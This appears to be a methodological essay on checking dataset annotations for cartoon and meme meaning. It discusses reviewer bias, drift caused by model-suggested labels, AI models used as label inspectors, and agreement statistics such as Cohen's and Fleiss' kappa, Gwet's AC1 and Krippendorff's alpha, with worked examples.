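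The same study suggests that people also anchor on other people's work. Reviewers left about 95% of a fellow student's answers unchanged, whereas two students who annotated sentences from scratch in a separate experiment agreed on only 88%. The comparison is rough because the first experiment used essays by learners of English and the second used newspaper sentences. A reviewer may also accept an answer that differs from their own because both are defensible, which is reasonable and probably very common with cartoons. But the builder then learns only that the reading is acceptable, and can't tell whether the inspector would have reached it.

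Adding more inspectors may not help if they all share a bias, a case that Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from DEEPEVAL's, analyse in *JABER*. Suppose the instruction session left all 18 of DEEPEVAL's inspectors with the impression that cartoons about hardship end in advice. They might then accept "keep learning" 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their acceptances would provide no evidence that the label is right, however many inspectors were added. A builder who started at even odds and wrongly believed that each acceptance tripled them would reach 27 to 1 after three inspectors.

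The same analysis finds that a new label can settle the question in some conditions where further inspection can't. This works only if the bias affects the new annotator less than it does the inspectors. Someone who attended the same instruction session might write the same advice, so it would be better to ask someone who didn't attend. The mathematics also assumes that there are two possible labels and that one is correct, which fits labelling a factual claim better than labelling a cartoon.

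A cheaper remedy is to have inspectors record their own label before they see the existing one. *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, used this method to check automatic labels. Six university participants labelled the agents' work with the automatic labels hidden, and the system locked their answers before showing them those labels and the reasons for them. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author similarly audited 420 items with the automatic scores hidden and left the disagreements for a separate pass.

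An inspector could write one sentence on what the cartoon means, lock it, and then vote on the annotator's label. That would take longer than voting alone, but less than writing a full entry with a description and title. It would also give DEEPEVAL two independent short readings of every cartoon. An inspector who had written "unequal access to schooling" could still accept "keep learning", and the builders would know that the two readings differed.

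An inspector's opinion of an annotator can also bias the review. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time soon form such an opinion. They may then miss mistakes by annotators they think are good and be too hard on acceptable work by those they don't. Shuffling different annotators' labels together and hiding the names could help prevent this and would take almost no effort.

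### Estimating the quality of both groups

Inspectors differ in how strict they are, and annotators differ in how well they write. Baba and Kashima's statistical model estimates both from the grades alone. *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* (Baba, 2018) sets out the model's equations, which have two stages.

In the first stage, each author has an average quality, and each piece of work falls somewhat above or below it. Some authors vary more than others. In the second stage, a reviewer forms an impression equal to the work's true quality plus the reviewer's usual bias and some random error. The reviewer then turns that impression into a grade, for example from 1 to 5. A computer looks for the qualities, biases and error sizes that best fit all the grades together.

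Suppose an annotator's labels average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An inspector who is usually generous by half a point, with a random error of 1 point, gives one of them a 3. Removing the generosity leaves 2.5. The inspector's impression is less precise than the annotator's record, so the model gives the record four times as much weight and estimates the quality at (4 × 4 + 2.5)/5, or 3.7. If the annotator were less consistent, with a standard deviation of 1, the two would count equally and the estimate would be 3.25. (This leaves out the step that turns impressions into whole grades.)

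The model uses the author's other work, so it can estimate quality even when each piece has only one reviewer. Baba and Kashima tested it on logos, image descriptions and translations, and it usually did better than a majority vote and another standard method. The gain was largest when there were few reviewers. For translations, the majority vote did best on one of the measures, perhaps because most of the reviewers were reliable.

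*Pairwise HITS* (Sunahase, Baba and Kashima, 2017) extended the idea to reviewers who choose the better of two pieces. Its experiment used 200 descriptions of 20 images. With one reviewer per pair, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.857 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.782 for a method that ignored who had written or judged each description. With five reviewers per pair, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.947 and 0.939. Knowing who wrote and judged each description is therefore most useful when each pair has few reviewers.

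The reference ranking is the weak point, because neither team had true quality scores and both calculated it from many reviewers' votes. A high correlation means that the method can predict a larger crowd's preferences from a few votes. If that crowd prefers uplifting messages, the method will learn to rank them higher too. Baba acknowledges that such methods assume reliable workers will agree on a correct answer, and that the methods aren't designed for tasks with several correct answers.

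An annotator who often sees protest where inspectors see encouragement would get a low quality estimate from such a model, which would then lower the score of that person's next label even if the inspector approved it. Using the model only to estimate inspectors' strictness would be safer. DEEPEVAL's inspectors made about 111 judgements each, enough to notice if one rejected 30% of labels while the others rejected 8%. The builders could then check that inspector's rejections to find out whether the person was careful, confused or reading the cartoons differently.

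### People who check a model's suggestions

AI models can now cheaply write labels for people to inspect, which reverses the usual order. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested this with 410 annotators and labels that leave room for interpretation. Most annotators read excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose the themes that applied from a list. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

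Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. Unaided annotators applied one theme, that people based their decisions on data, to four excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels would draw a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

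The effect on GPT-4's score was just as large. The study used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. People had checked every label in both answer keys, so a paper could truthfully describe either as human-verified.

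GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though those who had suggestions also had to answer an extra question about whether they were helpful. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident in their answers. Simple comprehension questions didn't detect the problem, because people failed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

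Some studies found less drift. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw a model's suggested labels for tweets agreed more with each other and were more accurate than those who didn't, and they corrected many of the model's errors. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the model and each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect of seeing the labels.

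Drift is probably worst where several answers are plausible, because annotators then have little reason to reject the suggested one. The meaning of a cartoon is an extreme case. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* proposes showing several alternatives instead of a single set of suggestions, which might reduce drift. M3R-Bench did something like this by showing its annotators proposals from five models, but a short list of ready-made answers may still have made them less likely to think of another.

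### AI models as inspectors

A model can also take the inspector's place. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber's data-labelling business that checks annotators' work as they do it. The system splits the written instructions into small rules and uses AI models to check each answer against them. It scored an F1 of 0.749 on artificial test cases, where 1 would mean no missed errors and no false alarms. In real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged.

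That 82% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an annotator whose pay depends on approval has good reason to change an answer the system flags, as the annotators in Buenos Aires did when a client disagreed with them. A check of this kind is fairly safe for rules such as "write about the message as well as the scene". But if it also flagged "protest" as a mistake for the two-children cartoon, most annotators would probably change that too.

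*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as inspectors. GPT, Claude and Gemini models labelled 1,881 messages from online maths tutors with the teaching move each made, such as prompting the student or correcting an error. A model then checked each label against the written definitions and either kept or changed it. Agreement with the answer key, measured by kappa, nearly doubled when models reviewed their own labels and rose by 37% on average when they reviewed another model's. Some of these cross-model pairings made the labels worse because certain reviewers were too strict or too lenient.

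Self-review did better, which is surprising, since people separate writing from judging partly because authors miss their own errors. Perhaps these models labelled too quickly the first time, and rereading the definitions helped. If so, the result is weak evidence about human annotators.

The answer key is also less independent of Gemini than it should be. One researcher and Gemini each labelled all the messages. Their labels differed on 501 messages, about 27%, and another person chose between the two without knowing which came from the model. That person chose Gemini's label 53% of the time. Hiding the source was good practice, and the near-even split suggests that the model's labels were about as good as the researcher's. But nobody checked the messages on which the two labels matched. As a result, Gemini's original labels matched the finished key on about 88% of messages, and the researcher's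 matched it on about 86%. A study that scores Gemini models against this key is therefore partly measuring how closely they match Gemini's own labels.

The same thing could happen to a benchmark on image meaning. *JABER* covers AI inspectors as well as human ones, and notes that models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, such as preferring the longer of two answers. Suppose a model inspects the labels for a set of cartoons and rejects every reading it rates as far-fetched. A later model from the same company will match the surviving labels unusually easily, which will raise its score for reasons unrelated to understanding cartoons.

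Models may be more useful for choosing which items people should check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined samples from two datasets that test whether models can translate English into formal logic. About 42% of the items in each sample contained annotation errors, and correcting them raised the accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. The project also built a system in which AI models pick out the items most likely to be wrong for people to check.

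For cartoons, several models could each write a meaning, and people could re-annotate the cartoons where the models differed most from the original label. These annotators shouldn't see the models' meanings or the original label until they have written their own, so that a model's disagreement is only a reason to ask another person. This method would miss any cartoon that the original annotator and the models had misread in the same way, so a builder would also need to send some randomly chosen cartoons for re-annotation.

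## Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement between two people who label the same cartoons independently is raw agreement, the share of labels that match. It is hard to interpret because people who pay no attention to the cartoons also agree some of the time. Two annotators who each toss a coin to choose between "encouragement" and "protest" will match on about half of the cartoons.

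Cohen's kappa, which Yang and colleagues report for DEEPEVAL, corrects for these chance matches when there are two annotators.

### From raw agreement to kappa

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether 100 cartoons express encouragement or protest.

| | Ben: encouragement | Ben: protest | Ana's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: encouragement | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ana: protest | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Ben's total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

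They agree on 45 + 45 cartoons, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement comes from the totals. Each answered "encouragement" half of the time. If they had assigned labels at those rates without looking at the cartoons, both would have said "encouragement" for 25% of them (0.5 × 0.5) and "protest" for another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50.

Kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

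The top of the fraction is how much Ana and Ben's agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed that level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

Now suppose Ana and Ben are inspectors who vote to keep or drop 100 labels. Both keep 85, both drop 5, and they disagree on the other 10. They still agree on 90 labels, but each keeps 90% of the labels, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is only 0.44.

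The lower figure is reasonable because two inspectors who keep nearly every label will often agree, even if they haven't read the labels. Of the 15 labels that at least one inspector wanted to drop, both wanted to drop only five.

### When almost every label is the same

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the others. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a project on the harms of AI, had two annotators check samples of its results, most of which were correct. For some samples in which one annotator gave the same answer every time, kappa was 0.000 even though raw agreement was high. This happens because the formula subtracts the agreement expected by chance from raw agreement. If Ana keeps every label and Ben keeps 95%, they agree on 95%, but chance agreement is also 95% (1 × 0.95), so kappa is 0.

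A few votes can also change kappa a lot. Suppose two inspectors review 100 labels. They keep the same 96, and each drops two that the other keeps. They agree on 96% of the labels, but kappa is −0.02. If each inspector also drops one of the labels the other dropped, they now drop two labels together and disagree on two, and kappa rises to 0.66. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports the same problem in ratings of legal summaries and calls it the "kappa paradox".

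One response is to use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Counting on Consensus* describes it as more stable when labels are lopsided. For two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of labels in one of them. For the inspectors who each kept 90%, chance agreement is then 0.18 instead of 0.82, and AC1 is 0.88, compared with a kappa of 0.44. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several kinds of kappa.

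However, AC1 can be far too high. Two inspectors who each keep 90% of labels at random would agree on 82% of them and get an AC1 of 0.78. Their kappa would be 0, which is correct because their votes give no information about particular labels. It would be best to publish the four counts in the table, so that anyone can calculate either measure.

### More annotators, scales and missing labels

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies. Suppose Ana sees encouragement in 80% of cartoons and Ben in 40%, and they agree on 60% of cartoons. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.44, and kappa is 0.29. Other measures pool everyone's labels before calculating chance agreement. The pooled share of encouragement is 60%, which raises chance agreement to 0.52 and lowers the result to 0.17. Pooling makes more sense if the annotators are supposed to be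 interchangeable, because it treats Ana's stronger tendency to see encouragement as part of the disagreement.

Fleiss' kappa uses pooled labels and works for any number of annotators, as long as each item has the same number of labels. For each item, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If five people label the two-children cartoon and split three to two, three pairs agree on the majority label and one pair agrees on the other label, so four of the ten pairs agree, or 0.40. The average of these shares over all items is the observed agreement, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

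Weighted kappa gives partial credit for answers that are close on an ordered scale. With four levels of offensiveness, answers one level apart get two-thirds of the credit for a match under linear weights and eight-ninths under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is no use for labels like "encouragement", "protest" and "nostalgia", which have no order.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

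Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of annotators and missing labels, which suits a project where each person labels only some of the cartoons. A builder can also choose how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha works for categories, ratings and written text. Even with two annotators and no missing labels, alpha can differ from Cohen's kappa, because alpha estimates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels and kappa uses each annotator's labels separately. *Counting on Consensus* therefore isn't quite right to call the two equivalent in this case. For Ana and Ben's 100 cartoons, alpha is 0.17 and Cohen's kappa is 0.29.

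### What counts as good agreement

Yang and colleagues call their 0.701 "substantial" because of a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch described their divisions of the kappa scale as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They had no evidence that data with a kappa of 0.61 was good enough for any particular purpose.

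Krippendorff, who developed alpha for research on the content of texts and media, is stricter. He asks for at least 0.800 and allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. These limits are also a matter of judgement, and he advises researchers to set the standard according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and those above 0.8 as strong. Depending on the thresholds used, a figure of 0.701 is therefore substantial, sufficient only for tentative conclusions, or generally acceptable.

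A confidence interval is more useful than a verbal label for describing agreement. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, report a kappa of 0.72 from 120 items, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.84. That interval includes values in three of Landis and Koch's bands. Halving its width would take about four times as many items. Yang and colleagues give no interval for their value of 0.701, so readers cannot tell whether it is distinguishable from 0.60.

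*Counting on Consensus* also discusses a proposal to replace fixed thresholds with replication. A second team would repeat the labelling, and researchers would compare the levels of agreement within each team. This would suit cartoons well, because the highest achievable agreement is unknown and surely differs between a captioned joke and an abstract drawing.

### Who sets the chance figure

The 0.72 also depends on Dai and colleagues' decision to set chance agreement at 0.50 instead of calculating it from the annotators' answers. In their benchmark, VPAC-Bench, annotators look at photographs of activities and record things like whether a tool has touched an object yet. Two annotators gave the same answer 86% of the time on average, and (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 is 0.72.

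They reason that the annotator has two plausible answers because they picked each photograph for being close to the boundary between two stages. That is a fair argument for the main label. But they call the result Cohen's kappa, when it is Bennett's S, an older measure that assumes all categories are equally common. If the annotators had used one answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would have been 0.68. Kappa would then have been (0.86 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.56, which is "moderate" agreement rather than "substantial".

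The 86% is also an average over several fields, including some with more than two categories, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some of these have skewed labels. One field records whether the person doing the activity is visible. If the answer is nearly always yes, chance agreement for that field is much higher than the assumed 0.50. For a field with four equally common categories, it is only 0.25. The true kappa could therefore be higher or lower than 0.72, and separate figures for each field would show which.

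*Multi-Label Agreement* points out that the figure for chance agreement comes from a model of how people would label if they weren't responding to the items, not from direct observation. Leaving chance out is still worse than using a modelled figure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI agents, found that 9% of the papers it examined reported only raw agreement.

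### What DEEPEVAL's 0.701 probably compares

The meaning of a kappa depends on which judgements it compares. DEEPEVAL's kappa of 0.701 most plausibly compares the inspectors' keep-or-drop verdicts, though this is only an inference.

If the inference is right, the raw agreement was probably very high. If two inspectors each reject 10% of labels, a kappa of 0.70 means they give the same verdict about 95% of the time. But they could reach this kappa even if they saw opposite messages in every cartoon, as long as both accepted any well-written interpretation. Suppose that one label in ten is careless, and that each inspector independently rejects 88% of the careless labels and 2% of the others. Their kappa will be 0.70.

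The average kappa of 0.701 may also combine separate kappas for description, title and meaning. If so, the kappa for meaning, which matters most for a benchmark about image meaning, could be well below 0.701. For example, hypothetical kappas of 0.85 for description, 0.70 for title and 0.55 for meaning would average 0.70.

DEEPEVAL's kappa may also be an average over pairs of inspectors. *Measurement Without Validity* objects to this when different people label different items, and recommends Fleiss' kappa or alpha instead. DEEPEVAL's 18 inspectors could form 153 pairs. If pairing was random, each pair shared six or seven cartoons on average, far too few for a stable kappa.

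None of this suggests that the inspectors did bad work. A kappa of 0.70 would be quite impressive when most verdicts are the same, but it would measure agreement on which labels are poor, not on what the cartoons mean. To measure agreement on meaning, the builders could have paid someone to write new meanings for 200 of the cartoons, which would have cost roughly $400 at the earlier estimate of $2 a label. They would then have needed a way to compare the old and new meanings, which are both free text.

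### Agreement between written meanings

Two annotators almost never use the same words, so the most direct method is to ask a third person whether two texts make the same claim. "Every child deserves schooling" and "education is a right for all" would match, but "keep learning even if you are poor" would not match either. The third person needs instructions on how similar two claims must be to count as a match. Some pairs should come from different cartoons on similar subjects, to show how often texts match by chance.

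A program can do the comparison more cheaply. BERTScore, a common choice, uses a language model to turn each word into numbers that reflect its context, and measures how closely the words of two texts match. For short phrases in M3R-Bench, the metaphor benchmark, Jiang and colleagues count two as the same if their BERTScore is at least 0.75. They tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.80 on 200 items and chose the one that best matched people's judgements, with an agreement of 0.91. That calibration is good practice, but a threshold that works for "solar farm" and "flowing river" might not work for a 37-word meaning.

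An uncalibrated BERTScore can make agreement look much stronger than it is. Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 Bangla memes with labels and written explanations for *BanglaMemeX*. They report an average BERTScore of 0.87 between different annotators' explanations of the same meme, and 0.86 to 0.87 for their descriptions of the metaphors in the text and image. These scores are not corrected for chance, so 0.87 doesn't mean annotators agreed 87% of the time.

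Their tests of AI models show that bad explanations can still get a high BERTScore. Explanations by Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, scored 0.669 against the human ones, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.692. Human raters gave the first model about 14 points and the second 81. Explanations can therefore score in the high 0.60s and still fail almost completely, so only the part of a score above that range indicates much about meaning. The 0.87 also covers only accepted annotations, after poorly rated ones had been sent back for rewriting, so the first attempts probably agreed less.

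### Using distance to correct for chance

Krippendorff's alpha can correct agreement on free text for chance, as Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) explain in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*. The method uses a distance function that gives 0 for identical texts and larger numbers for less similar ones. The average distance between texts about the same item is the observed disagreement. The average distance between texts about different items estimates the disagreement expected by chance. If meanings written for the same cartoon are 0.4 apart on average and meanings written for different cartoons are 0.8 apart, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

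The result depends heavily on the distance function. Braylan and colleagues applied four distance functions to the same English translations that crowd workers had made from Japanese.

| Distance function | What it compares | Alpha | Sigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levenshtein | Edits needed to turn one text into the other | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | Shared words and phrases | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | Shared words and phrases, adapted to single sentences | 0.17 | 0.81 |
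| BERTScore | Words in context | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The translators' agreement was the same in every row, but alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45 depending on the distance function. All four values are below Krippendorff's limit of 0.667, though Braylan and colleagues considered the translations acceptable. Levenshtein distance, which ignores meaning, gives a higher alpha than GLEU. An alpha for free text is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing the distance function, and the usual thresholds don't apply to it.

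Part of the problem is that alpha compares two average distances and ignores their spread. Braylan and colleagues propose another measure, sigma, which is the share of same-item distances for which fewer than 5% of different-item distances are smaller. With BERTScore as the distance function, sigma was 0.90, so about 90% of pairs of translations of the same sentence were clearly closer than translations of unrelated sentences. The researchers choose the distance function with a separate test of how well it distinguishes same-item from different-item distances, and BERTScore did best on that too.

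Sigma is easier to understand, but it would make agreement on cartoons too easy to reach. "Poor children should keep learning" and "schools shut out poor children" are opposite readings of the two-children cartoon, but both mention schooling and poverty, so they would be much closer to each other than to a text about oil prices. Sigma would count them as agreement even though the annotators had agreed only on the subject. A stricter version could draw the different-item texts from other cartoons about education, so that sharing a subject would not be enough to count as agreement.

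People can also match texts to images, as in the image-selection test described earlier. If someone reads a written meaning and picks the cartoon it belongs to from four on related subjects, guessing is right 25% of the time. A success rate of 85% is then (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.80, on the same scale as kappa. This method needs no distance function, but it can't separate the encouragement reading from the protest reading. That requires asking people directly whether two texts make the same claim.

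### Deeper questions, lower agreement

M3R-Bench shows most clearly how agreement changes as the question gets harder, because the same three people answered several questions about the same items. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement on 200 metaphorical examples from outside the benchmark. Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 for whether there was a metaphor and 0.81 for the overall attitude. Semantic agreement was 0.71 for the target (what the metaphor describes) and 0.68 for the source (what it compares the target to). Agreement on the complete four-part answer was 0.64.

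As Jiang and colleagues note, these statistics are not directly comparable. The first two are kappas, while the others appear to be shares of matching answers, uncorrected for chance. But this difference probably makes the fall in agreement look smaller than it is. The 200 examples were supposed to be metaphorical, so nearly everyone should have answered "yes" to the first question. If 90% of the answers were "yes", a kappa of 0.85 means raw agreement of about 97%. Raw agreement would then fall from 97% on whether there is a metaphor to 68% on what the source is.

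The disagreements also seem to fall on the same items. If the figures are shares of items, the annotators agreed on the source in 68% of cases and on everything in 64%, so when they agreed on the source, they agreed on the rest about 94% of the time. The annotators apparently all read most examples the same way, and disagreed on several parts of each of the others.

The annotators were unanimous on 69% of the items in the benchmark itself, which is surprisingly high for items chosen to be difficult. Besides the influence of the models' proposals, one possible explanation is that 490 of the 1,000 items turned out not to contain a metaphor, and annotators who all answer "no metaphor" don't have to agree on a target or source.

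The pattern in BanglaMemeX is similar but weaker. Its three annotators labelled each meme for humour, sarcasm, offensiveness, motivational intent and overall sentiment. Sakib and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa separately for each possible answer against all the others. Agreement was highest for offensiveness, which often depends on particular words, and lowest for overall sentiment.

| Dataset | Question | Measure | Agreement |
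| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3R-Bench | Is there a metaphor? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.85 |
| M3R-Bench | What is the overall attitude? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.81 |
| M3R-Bench | What is the target? | Semantic agreement | 0.71 |
| M3R-Bench | What is the source? | Semantic agreement | 0.68 |
| M3R-Bench | All four parts together | Four-field agreement | 0.64 |
| BanglaMemeX | How offensive is it? | Fleiss' kappa for each answer | 0.73 to 0.81 |
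| BanglaMemeX | How funny is it? | Fleiss' kappa for each answer | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| BanglaMemeX | Is it motivational? | Fleiss' kappa for each answer | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| BanglaMemeX | How sarcastic is it? | Fleiss' kappa for each answer | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| BanglaMemeX | What is the overall sentiment? | Fleiss' kappa for each answer | 0.60 to 0.70 |

Sentiment may have the lowest agreement partly because of how agreement was measured. It has five ordered answers, and the measure counted "positive" and "very positive" as complete disagreement, whereas weighted kappa would have given partial credit for close answers.

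There is also an error in these figures. Sakib and colleagues report kappas of 0.72 and 0.69 for "motivational" and "not motivational", but the two should be identical. These are the only two answers to the question, so people who agree that a meme is one must also agree that it isn't the other. Differences of a few hundredths between the other categories therefore shouldn't be given much importance.

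The evidence that agreement falls with depth comes from few annotators and from measures that are not fully comparable. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, and it makes it more likely that agreement in DEEPEVAL is lower for meanings than for descriptions, a difference the average doesn't show.

### Majorities

Some projects report how often a majority of annotators agreed, which usually sounds more impressive than kappa. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people to choose which of two pairs of words or images had members that were more alike. Among comparisons judged by more than one person, 75.7% had a majority, but an odd number of judges choosing between two options always produces one. When exactly two people judged a comparison, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, and Cohen's kappa was 0.056. With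 three judges, Fleiss' kappa was 0.077.

For two options, chance agreement is lowest, at 0.50, when the answers are evenly split. These low values therefore reflect how little the participants agreed. Li and colleagues are wrong to blame them partly on the nearly even split, which they believe raises chance agreement.

Agreement was much higher for IRFL, the dataset of idioms and pictures. Five workers judged each picture, choosing from five possible answers. At least three chose the same answer in 94% of cases, at least four in 70%, and all five in 43%. Yosef and colleagues compare the 94% with a chance rate of 29%, which assumes that workers pick all five answers equally often. But "figurative" and "none" were far more common than the other answers. At roughly the rates in the finished dataset, at least three workers would agree by chance about 55% of the time.

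The majority figures also allow an estimate of Fleiss' kappa, which Yosef and colleagues don't report. Five workers form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree when the workers are unanimous, six agree when four workers do, and three or four agree when only three workers do. Overall, about 67% to 70% of pairs agreed. Given the finished dataset's label rates, about 30% would agree by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.55. This is respectable for a subjective task but "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, which is lower agreement than most readers would infer from the 94% figure.

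Agreement was lowest for pictures that most workers considered both figurative and literal. All five workers agreed on 33% of these pictures, compared with 45% of those that most considered figurative and 53% of those that most considered irrelevant.

### Agreement without correctness

Chance correction removes only the matches expected from people's overall labelling habits, so it leaves in matches that have a common cause other than the right answer. If Ana and Ben both take "Here" in the two-children cartoon as a remark about location, and make similar mistakes on other cartoons, their kappa can be 1. Braylan and colleagues warn that annotators can agree while sharing a systematic bias. They describe the common precaution of measuring agreement first and then checking a sample of the agreed labels against what the project wanted.

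A shared background can have the same effect without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two groups of people read cartoons differently. Two people from the same group agree 90% of the time, but two people from different groups agree only 30% of the time. If there are two equally common labels, a builder who recruits from one group will report a kappa of 0.80. A builder who recruits equally from both groups will find about 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.20, even though the cartoons are the same and the annotators are just as careful.

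BanglaMemeX's three annotators were all native Bangla speakers aged 21 to 24 who studied linguistics at the same university. Sakib and colleagues chose them because they were well placed to understand the memes. But their kappas are weak evidence that people of other ages and backgrounds would choose the same labels, and Sakib and colleagues suggest using a more varied group in future work.

Training can raise agreement further. Before the main work, the BanglaMemeX annotators labelled 50 memes, discussed their differences, and started on the rest only once their agreement was satisfactory. When a meme had several plausible readings, the guidelines also required them to choose the one with the most support in common Bangla cultural understanding. This rule suits a project that wants the shared reading, but it changes what agreement measures. Annotators who correctly guess the more common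 reading and record it will agree more often, even if their own readings still differ.

Builders could show how much of their annotators' agreement comes from training by publishing the agreement figure for practice items, measured before any discussion. In a project like IRFL, which gave workers feedback after each batch, separate figures for the first and last batches would also help. A rise could mean that workers had conformed or just that they had learned the categories. If agreement rose mainly on pictures that were both figurative and literal, it would be worth asking the workers who changed their answers whether they now saw something different.

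## Telling mistakes from different readings

An agreement figure shows how often annotators differ, but not why. Dataset builders need to know whether an unusual label is a mistake, which they should correct, or another defensible reading, which they may want to keep.

### Noise or information

Most projects treat disagreement as noise and try to remove it. For *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025), a dataset of Chinese internet memes, one author labelled the memes for profanity, offensiveness and type, and two others checked the labels. The three discussed any differences and settled them by majority vote. They report 100% agreement on profanity and offensiveness, but this is the agreement after discussion and doesn't show how often they initially disagreed.

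*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for removing disagreement. Annotators at two companies searched memes for 22 persuasion techniques, including loaded language and the "thought-terminating cliché", a phrase that shuts down argument. Two people annotated each meme separately, then settled on an answer with a third. An expert in argumentation re-annotated a sample of the memes and discussed the errors with the annotators every week.

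Discussion brought the labels much closer to the expert's, raising kappa from 0.13–0.38 for individual annotators to 0.46–0.61 for their joint answers. The expert found 706 labels that didn't belong and 1,102 missing ones. Labels that didn't belong tended to become less common soon after feedback, which suggests that annotators had misunderstood some definitions. Missing labels persisted, and Bassi and colleagues suggest that overload, lapses of attention and different interpretations of the memes could all contribute. Some of the 1,102 omissions may therefore reflect readings that the expert didn't share, but there is no way to tell how many with only one expert.

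The opposing view is that several labels can be right. The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that some tasks have one objective answer while others allow several valid ones, and she proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement among valid answers. Researchers such as Valerio Basile and Federico Cabitza have developed perspectivism, the practice of keeping each annotator's label as evidence of that person's view instead of merging the labels into one.

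Perspectivists don't claim that every label is right. Bassi and colleagues cite a warning from Cabitza and others that a dataset with a lot of disagreement may be rich or merely noisy, and that you can't tell which from an agreement figure. The dispute is mostly about what to do when nobody knows the cause of a disagreement. Keeping the individual labels seems safer, because other researchers can merge them later but can't recover a minority reading if only the majority label is published.

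### Two kinds of guidelines

Whether a disagreement is a mistake also depends on what the builder asked for. In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished prescriptive guidelines, under which every annotator applies one given view, from descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own. If most viewers see encouragement in the two-children cartoon, an annotator who sees protest has made a mistake when the instruction is "choose the reading most viewers would share", but not when it is "write what the cartoon means to you".

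Prescriptive guidelines are most justified when somebody has to apply a rule consistently, such as a website's policy on offensive posts. The builder can check annotators' labels against the rule, correct mistakes, and publish the rule so that outsiders know which view the labels reflect. For cartoons, a rule such as "give the meaning the artist stated in an interview" would have the same advantages.

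Descriptive guidelines are better when the builder wants to know how people actually read an image. If 40% of viewers see protest in a drawing, a rule that forces everyone to choose encouragement discards that information. But descriptive guidelines also make checking harder, since an inspector can no longer reject a label just for giving an unusual reading.

Both kinds are defensible, but the guidelines must specify one, or annotators will answer different questions. Organisciak (2015), in *Design Problems in Crowdsourcing*, found that labels from even careful, trustworthy workers were less reliable when those workers interpreted the instructions differently.

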